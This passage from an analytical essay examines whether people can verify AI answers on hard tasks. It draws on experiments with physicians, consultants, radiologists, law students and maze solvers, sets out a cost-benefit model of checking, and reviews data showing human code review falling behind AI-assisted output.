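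People can score poorly after wrong advice because the task is hard, even if the advice has little effect. In another of Liu's datasets, a trip-planning experiment with 258 people and three levels of complexity, final accuracy after wrong advice varied from 21% to 72% between conditions. Accuracy had varied almost as much before people saw any advice, and once Liu took those first answers into account, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119). On average, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

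These experiments make it likely that people who don't know the answer are bad at telling wrong AI answers from right ones. There is much weaker evidence that people keep getting worse at this as tasks get harder, because the comparisons that include both right and wrong answers group questions by how people rate themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty independently but analysed only the wrong answers.

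*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well AI models check right and wrong solutions to problems of increasing difficulty. As the problems got harder, the models got worse at recognising right solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent trend. On harder problems, the models more often made mistakes in their own working and then rejected a right solution that disagreed with it. People who check an answer by solving the problem again could fail in the same way, and in an experiment that included only wrong answers, their rejections would look like good judgment.

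## Whether AI makes people more or less accurate on hard tasks

Even people who can't spot an AI's mistakes may do better with it than without it, depending on how often it is right:

accuracy with AI = q × R + (1 − q) × W

where q is the share of tasks that the AI gets right, R is the share that people get right when the AI is right, and W is the share that they get right when it is wrong. This is only a weighted average, so it holds for any task and any group of people.

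In the abstract by Shaw and Nave, people's accuracy rises 25 points when the AI is right and falls 15 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right a fraction q of the time, average accuracy rises when 25q > 15(1 − q), which means q must be above 37.5%. With the more exact figures in the results, the threshold is 36%.

In the experiment behind the phrase "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave set their chatbot to give correct answers about half the time, which is above the threshold. Access to it raised accuracy: people who could use it got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for people who couldn't.

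### Why the threshold moves

The 37.5% threshold comes from one set of puzzles and one group of people. Someone who copies every AI answer breaks even when the AI is as accurate as they are alone, which would be 45.8% for these puzzles. The actual threshold was lower because, on balance, the chatbot corrected 46% of the answers people would have got wrong and turned only 31% of their right answers wrong.

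People's accuracy without AI also limits how much they can gain or lose by using it. If they would get 95% of a set of questions right alone, a perfect AI can add only 5 points, while a bad one can take away up to 95. If they would get 5% right, it's the other way round. The threshold therefore tends to be low on tasks that people find hard, which counts against the claim that accuracy falls on those tasks.

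Shaw and Nave also chose at random which questions the chatbot got wrong. A real AI fails more on some questions than on others, and people may find the same questions hard. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to show how much this matters. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical texts, and could then change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download.

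The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table splits their 736 answers by whether CORA was right, using the published counts.

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
| Physician right afterward | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Change in points | +16.1 | −18.5 |

With these figures the threshold is 18.5/(16.1 + 18.5), or 53%, compared with 37.5% for the puzzles. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians still gained.

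The physicians also did much worse alone on the questions that CORA got wrong. Half of the 37-point gap between their overall unaided accuracy of 70.8% and the 33.7% in the last column was there before they saw any advice, so bad advice doesn't explain the whole gap.

Chanda and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from the physicians simply thinking again. The thresholds also weight all errors equally.

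### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

The best-known evidence that AI can lower accuracy comes from an experiment with 758 staff at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it. They used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023 and first released their results that September.

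About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, which GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Graders gave their work an average of 5.7 out of 10, or 5.9 for those who also had the prompting materials, compared with 4.4 for work done without AI.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised the task over several rounds of testing so that GPT-4 could not do it without a lot of guidance.

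| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time in minutes | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Coherence score out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The experiment used a task that GPT-4 gets wrong, so q in the formula is close to zero and only W remains. The result is good evidence that bad AI output can lower skilled people's accuracy by 14 to 25 points. But the experiment didn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks, so it can't show whether GPT-4 made them less accurate over a normal week. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task is a limitation.

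The consultants with the prompting materials did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The materials may have made them more willing to trust the tool, which would be consistent with their also finishing fastest.

The brand problem was hard for GPT-4 but not especially hard for people, since 84.5% of those without AI solved it. It illustrates that people can't easily tell which tasks are beyond an AI, because a task the AI fails can look much like one it does well. That's a serious problem, but a different one from accuracy falling on tasks that people find hard.

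Graders who hadn't been told the right recommendation scored each argument for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. Among consultants who recommended the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without, who averaged 5.3. A manager checking memos written with GPT-4 would therefore see more wrong recommendations than in memos written without it, and the wrong ones would be better argued.

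The 60% and 70.6% were measured more than three years ago, with a model that few people would now choose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier models could not. If a current model took proper account of the interviews, AI might raise accuracy in the same experiment, but by at most 15.5 points, because 84.5% of participants without AI were already correct.

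### Radiologists and an uncertain AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested an older kind of AI with 227 professional radiologists. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that estimates the probability of each of several conditions from a chest X-ray. It gives no explanation and doesn't use the patient's history. One of the experiment's registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), lists dates from January to May 2022.

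The radiologists gave their own probabilities for each patient, sometimes after seeing CheXpert's and sometimes without seeing them. Agarwal and colleagues also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

CheXpert was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a condition above patients without it. When the radiologists could see CheXpert's probabilities, their own moved 18% closer to the model's, but on average the radiologists were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their errors, by 4%.

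Seeing CheXpert's probabilities did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, but the effect varied with the probability shown. Radiologists became more accurate when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one.

It's odd that extra information can make experts less accurate, since they could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine their own reading of an X-ray with the AI's. In the version that best fits the data, radiologists give the AI's reading too little weight and also treat it as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only lose some of the AI's benefit, but treating the readings as independent counts the same evidence twice, which can make radiologists less accurate than they would be without the AI.

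Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides from its shape that it is harmless, and puts the chance of the condition at 10%. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 40%. The odds at 40% are about 2.7 times the odds at 20%, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence multiplies their own odds by 2.7 and ends up at 23%. But if the AI detected only the shadow that the radiologist had already explained, its estimate adds no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 10%.

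Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes when they combine the AI's reading with their own. If they combined the two correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

The results support part of the verification claim, because people did worst with the AI on cases that were hard for the AI. But CheXpert displayed probabilities, so people could see when its predictions were uncertain. A chatbot may state a guess as confidently as a near certainty, so the finding may not carry over to chatbots. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring adds that generative AI has no natural benchmark for the best possible use of its output, which makes it harder to tell whether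 people are using it well.

### Beating the person without beating the AI

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons across 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

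On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Expressing the differences in standard deviations makes it possible to combine experiments that scored performance in different ways.

The comparison with people alone is the one that matters for whether AI lowers accuracy, and it goes against the claim. The other comparison matters to somebody deciding whether to have a person involved at all. Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples, show how the results can diverge:

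| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Either one right, if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People judging hotel reviews were 14 points more accurate with the AI's help, but they would have gained 18 points by copying its answers. People classifying birds with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The last column shows roughly the highest accuracy a person could reach by always knowing whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. The people classifying birds came fairly close to that level.

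This fits the wider pattern. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If they're right, knowledge of the task helps people both to answer and to check the AI's answers, and they are less able to do either when a task is hard.

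How pairs compared with the better partner varied between experiments, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences, not chance. On average, pairs did worse than the better partner when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, pairs seemed to do slightly better than either partner (+0.19), but that estimate is based on only 34 results and the true difference could be zero.

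The design of the experiments may also have held people back. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went along. The typical participant had one session of 30 tasks and no practice. Human–AI pairs tended to do better when people got feedback, but the difference is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

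### Trials on hard professional work

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis came before current chatbots. Several later trials tested language models on difficult professional cases, and in some the gains were very large.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors could name up to three possible diagnoses. Those working without AI included the right one 37.2% of the time. The others answered first, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and their final answers included the right one 57.5% of the time.

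These cases were clearly hard for people, and AI raised accuracy by 20 points compared with a group of doctors who didn't have it. A before-and-after comparison would put the gain at 32 points, because the doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions. They may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The comparison between groups is fairer, though the doctors without AI had no other reference material to consult.

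Medical students gained even more in a 68-participant rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026). Students with a language model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. When nobody can solve a case alone, a wrong AI answer can't lower the number of right diagnoses, though it may do other harm.

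Bentegeac and colleagues also describe a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country. After taking a course on using AI, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without one.

Not every trial found a gain. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases to work through using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second trial tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they took about two minutes longer per case. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), two formats of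 advice raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Written cases are also tidier than real ones. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that wasn't significant before or after adjustment. With so few failures in either group, the model had little room to help, so the trial is better evidence about routine care than about hard cases.

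In law, the results changed with the models. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources. The trial involved 127 students (BABL AI, *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, 2025), who produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks (Michigan Law, 2025).

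Better legal work isn't necessarily more accurate. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry), the overall grade was an average of scores for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The consultants with GPT-4 wrote more coherently, but more of them were wrong. The law professors did have detailed grading instructions, and they scored accuracy separately.

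People who already do a task well may gain less from AI. In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, according to the summary of the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, in which Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discussed the trial.

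### When the AI does better alone

Several of the medical studies also tested the AI alone, and in each of them it did better than the doctors using it. The table includes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways of working with AI; its entry is based on a summary by Bentegeac and colleagues. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

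| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% | about 13% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The last column shows how far the doctors moved from their own accuracy toward the AI's. If they had copied every AI answer without checking, they would have matched its accuracy, so the way they checked made their final answers less accurate.

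In the kidney trial, the doctors' first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right in 178 cases. The doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. They gave up only one of 69 right answers because of a wrong suggestion, so underreliance led to far more errors than overreliance did. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the rate at which doctors gave way to bad advice may be higher than one in 69.

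Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the ability to recognise a correct suggestion may be a more important bottleneck than the model's accuracy. This is also a verification bottleneck, but the claim is about people who believe wrong answers on hard tasks, whereas these doctors mostly disbelieved right ones.

Based on the dermatology counts, physicians would have been right 94% of the time if they had always known whether to keep their own answer or take CORA's. They were actually right 82.6% of the time, and CORA was right 87.5% of the time. So although AI had made the physicians more accurate, their ability to check its answers still limited their accuracy.

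Fact-checkers had the same difficulty in an experiment that Moehring described to Krass. They saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they were less accurate than it would have been alone, and they sometimes overruled it when its estimate was 95%. The main cause seemed to be that they overestimated their own knowledge.

These results don't settle whether AI should make diagnoses without a doctor. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their cases presented selected information around a single diagnosis, while real records are scattered and full of irrelevant detail. An AI that scores 77% on prepared cases may do worse when someone first has to decide what information to give it.

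### When the claim holds

People who use an AI will score at least q × R even if they never catch its errors, where q is the share of tasks the AI gets right and R is the share of those tasks that people also get right. If both are 90%, people will score at least 81%, so using the AI could only make someone less accurate if they would score above 81% alone.

Few people score that well on tasks they find hard. Accuracy is most likely to fall where people are good at a task and the AI is worse, as with the consultants. It can also fall when a task is hard for both, if the AI is weaker and people follow it anyway. But the claim that people do worse with AI on hard tasks is wrong where the AI is clearly better than the person, as in the kidney cases.

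The tasks in each group change with every generation of models. Companies have released newer models than any in these trials, so the gains on the same tasks may now be larger than those measured. But people may bring harder tasks to better models, in which case the error rate would fall more slowly than it does on a fixed test.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. In 48 cases in the dermatology study, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those persuaded by the answer may have rated its citations more favorably. But if wrong answers are harder to reject when they cite a plausible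 source, better sourcing could remove the errors that are easy to spot and leave these.

When a new AI model makes fewer but subtler errors, the people with the most to lose are those who were good at catching errors before. Suppose the model cuts errors from 20 in 100 answers to 5, but people catch only a tenth of the ones that remain. Someone who used to catch half the errors would then miss 4.5 instead of 10, but someone who used to catch nine in ten would miss 4.5 instead of 2.

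## What checking costs and when people skip it

Someone who could catch an AI's mistake may still decide not to look for it. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of them may have done so only once, so the figure doesn't measure how often people skip checks. It also doesn't show that skipping them was a mistake, since low-stakes text such as a lunch invitation doesn't need every word verified. But in 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for AI errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

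Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how much time, effort and knowledge the check takes.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Suppose someone needs two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,633. If they try the prime numbers in order, they will fail 23 times before they reach 89. If an AI gives them 89 × 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing how the AI found it. The longer the number, the more work the AI's answer saves.

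A program can also be much faster to check than to write, if it comes with good tests. A payroll manager who wants a program to calculate holiday pay may have 200 past cases with known answers. Writing the program might take days, but running it on all 200 cases takes seconds. Somebody had to work out those answers first, though, so part of the work of checking was done earlier.

Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt within two years. Nobody can look up the outcome yet, and judging the AI's reasoning takes much the same research as making a forecast. Waiting doesn't help much either. If the supplier survives, the forecast may still have been good, because a 70% chance of bankruptcy leaves a 30% chance of survival.

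A blood test can sometimes settle whether a diagnosis is right, but often a second doctor has to weigh the same symptoms and possible diseases as the first. A long argument usually takes a lot of work to check because one wrong step can invalidate it, and the reader also has to think of what it left out. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are an exception.

An easy check may cover only part of what matters. If someone asks for the prime factors of 1,001 and gets 7 × 143, the multiplication is correct but the answer is wrong, because 143 is 11 × 13. The holiday-pay program could pass all 200 tests and still save everyone's salary in a file that the whole company can open. In the production problem from the three-wave study, adding up the units and the profit took seconds but couldn't show whether a better plan existed.

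How much work checking takes also depends on who does it. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that a person who asks for legal language or complex code may not know what a good result looks like, and may not recognise a failure even after it happens. Such a person would need to learn some law before checking a contract.

### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

The idea that people overrely on AI because checking isn't worth the effort comes largely from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Earlier researchers had often attributed overreliance to cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose between accepting an answer, checking it and doing the task themselves by weighing the effort each option takes against its likely benefit.

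In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

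People who saw only the suggested exit overrelied more on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on either size, but it reduced overreliance on the largest mazes. This fits the cost-benefit account, because the highlight saves a lot of effort on a large maze but none on a small one, which takes about as long to solve as the highlighted route takes to follow.

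The highlight helped because it was easy to follow. Another group got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlight, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the easiest version to check, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero.

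The strongest evidence that people were choosing whether to check comes from the experiment on rewards. The same people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits in the 50-cent half. The mazes were equally hard in both halves, so people probably made more effort when the reward was higher.

In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit payment to see the AI's route as well as its suggested exit. They gave up about 17 credits more for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So they valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

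On the largest mazes, the highlight raised accuracy as well as reducing overreliance, so people seem to have been telling right routes from wrong ones rather than just rejecting more of both. A bigger limitation is that every wrong route had a visible flaw. A chatbot's calculation can be correct at every step but start from the wrong interest rate, and tracing the steps won't reveal that.

### How much checking is worthwhile

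Huang and colleagues turn the cost-benefit idea into a model of an employee who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The employee chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is d, the chance of delegating the task, and the other is s, the effort put into checking. As in the simpler version given earlier, the employee redoes the whole task after catching an error. The chance that the final answer is right is

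p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

where p_w and p_a are again the worker's and the AI's chances of being right alone, and the share of AI errors caught, φ(s), now depends on effort. If using the AI is free, the worker's expected cost is

cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing the task and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The worker gains b from a right answer and loses ℓ from a wrong one, so their payoff is

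payoff = b × p − ℓ × (1 − p) − cost

The employer has a payoff of the same form but usually has more at stake and bears only part of the worker's cost.

For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as d rises, so the worker does best by either always delegating or never delegating, unless the two options are exactly tied. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can flip that choice. Huang and colleagues see this as a reason oversight might collapse suddenly instead of fading.

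In their main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a right answer and loses 6 from a wrong one. The following calculations assume that the effort of doing the task is equivalent to a loss of 2.5. Doing the task alone is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5, or 2.0. Handing it to the AI without checking the answer is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35, or 3.1. So the worker prefers to use the AI, which is wrong more often but saves them the work.

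Checking costs s, and the share of errors caught is

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as)

where a is the worker's skill at checking. The formula has diminishing returns, so the first few minutes of checking catch more than the next few.

Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, which is worth 10.5. Redoing the task costs 2.5, so each caught error is worth 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, and 35% of 8 is 2.8. The payoff from delegating and checking is therefore

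3.1 + 2.8 × φ(s) − s

For a good checker, with a = 1, the best level of effort is about 0.68. When a is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even the first bit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the worker does best by checking nothing. The table shows the best level of effort for several values of a, along with the employer's payoff if it gains 14 from a right answer, loses 12 from a wrong one and bears 30% of the worker's cost.

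| | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Final answer right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates, a = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, a = 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Delegates, a = 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegates, a = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

All four workers gain by delegating, but the employer loses if a is below about 0.37. Some of the workers who cost it money do check the AI's answers, but not well enough. They are all doing what pays them best, and none of them is lazy or mistaken about the AI.

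Even at the maximum effort of 1, a poor checker (a = 0.1) would catch 17% of the AI's errors and be right 69% of the time, which is worse than working alone. The employer would do better to keep that worker off the AI for this task. Paying people to check can help those near the skill threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. If the employer pays 0.2 for each unit of checking effort, that threshold drops from 0.18 to 0.14.

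A better AI can also lower the success rate. For example, a faster worker might be able to do the task at a cost of 1 but be very bad at checking. Working alone is worth 3.5 to this worker, more than the 3.1 from unchecked delegation, so they ignore the AI and are right 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes worth 3.8, so the worker switches and their success rate falls to 70%. If the AI were right more than 75% of the time, switching would raise the success rate instead.

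### Why the model's workers stop checking hard tasks

Huang and colleagues extend the model to tasks of varying difficulty, from h = 0 (easiest) to h = 1 (hardest). As difficulty rises, the worker's success rate falls from 100% to 50%, the AI's falls from 100% to 30%, and the cost of each unit of checking effort rises from 0.5 to 1.5. For the worker in the main example, doing the task costs 5h, so a task of difficulty 0.5 costs 2.5, the same as before.

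The table applies these assumptions to a worker with middling skill at checking (a = 0.5), who delegates at every level of difficulty shown.

| Difficulty | AI right alone | Worker right alone | Value of catching one error | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 87.5% | 11 | 0.60 | 38% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 75% | 8 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% |
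| 0.75 | 47.5% | 62.5% | 5 | 0.45 | 31% | 58% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

On the hardest tasks, the AI is wrong 70% of the time and the worker checks none of its answers. Errors are common, but catching one is hardly worth it, because the worker must then do the task themselves, which takes a lot of effort and succeeds only half the time. Compared with working alone, the worker using the AI does slightly better on the easier tasks and 20 percentage points worse on the hardest.

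This is a small example of the verification bottleneck, and it arises without overconfidence or fluent explanations. It does depend on the figures Huang and colleagues chose, which make the AI less accurate than the worker at every level above zero. If the AI were more accurate than the worker, as GPT-5 was in the kidney cases, accepting all of its output would be better than working alone.

The model also assumes that checking takes more effort as tasks get harder. In the mazes, the effort of checking rose far less than the effort of solving, because following a highlighted line is easy even on a large grid. Explanations therefore became more useful as the mazes got harder, whereas in the model checking becomes less worthwhile as tasks get harder. Predicting whether people will check hard tasks of a particular kind in real life requires knowing whether the check gets harder along with the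 task.

Several other assumptions matter:

- The worker knows how often the AI is right. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which the worker believes 70% when the truth is 65%, and unchecked delegation becomes more common.
- The worker never rejects a right answer. Doctors in the kidney trial did this often.
- The worker has to redo the task after catching an error and can't leave it undone. On the hardest tasks in the table, the worker expects to lose whether they delegate or not, and many people would refuse the job.
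- Skill at checking never changes, although people could get better with practice or worse without it.

The model has hardly been tested against data so far. Huang and colleagues fit it to one radiologist from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, counting a case as right only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of the experts. They report success rates of 44.7% for the radiologist alone, 36.8% for the AI and 39.5% for the two together, and infer that the radiologist caught about 9% of the AI's errors. With 38 cases, those rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 right answers, so the estimate depends on a single case. They also left out cases in which the radiologist overruled a correct AI, because the model doesn't allow for them. They present the fit as an illustration and don't claim it confirms the model.

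### When there is more to check than people can manage

In the model, an employee has one task and no time limit. At work, tasks keep arriving, and when AI speeds up production, someone has to decide what to do with the output that nobody has time to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of this. They followed 802 developers at the software company that ordered a doubling of output. Proposed code changes per developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. They estimate that AI accounted for between half and all of the increase, though the company didn't assign the tools at random.

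Over the same period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Since the number of changes had roughly tripled, those percentages hide two different trends. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterward:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
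| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more code changes than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference, and the share of changes they looked at rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate how good these automated reviewers are.

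The company let more code through without human review, so output wasn't limited to what reviewers could handle. There was also some delay, as AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of the same size by the same developer. A shortage of checking can therefore show up as a delay or as unchecked work, and someone who looks only at output will miss the unchecked work.

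The unchecked code doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures are coarse and would miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may not have been catching many problems, or the problems may appear later.

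Other data suggest that some flaws remain for a while. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes an analysis of 304,362 AI-written code changes from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The changes had introduced about 485,000 problems, and 24.2% of those the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the code. But 89% of the problems were "code smells", signs of clumsy design that often aren't errors. The figures also don't show whether code written by people would have had fewer problems.

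### From code to finished software

Writing code is an early step in making software, so if a later step is the bottleneck, AI tools should increase coding activity more than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared how their output changed. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

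The gains were much smaller for finished work. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180% rise in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no rise in total app use.

They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Their evidence includes an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. For AI and human effort they estimate 0.25, which is close to that end. A standard formula with this elasticity shows what it implies. If A is the amount of work done with AI and H is the work that still needs people, both starting at 1 and with equal weight, then

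output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work (A) rises to 2.8 and human work (H) doesn't change, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. With A at 2.8, 10% more human work would bring the total gain to 36%. In this illustration, human work is a bottleneck in the full sense, because a little more of it raises output more than any further increase in AI work would.

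*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) interprets the figures from Demirer and colleagues as evidence that the bottleneck has moved downstream from writing code. That seems right, but the downstream work includes much more than checking. People also have to decide what to build, fit new code into old systems, and win users. Total app use stayed flat, which suggests that the limit is partly a lack of demand, and more checking would not fix that. The figures are therefore clearer evidence that human work in general is the bottleneck than that checking is.

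*Beyond Code Generation* also cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably. One would expect this if they checked less, but the study only compares organisations, so it can't show that AI was the cause.

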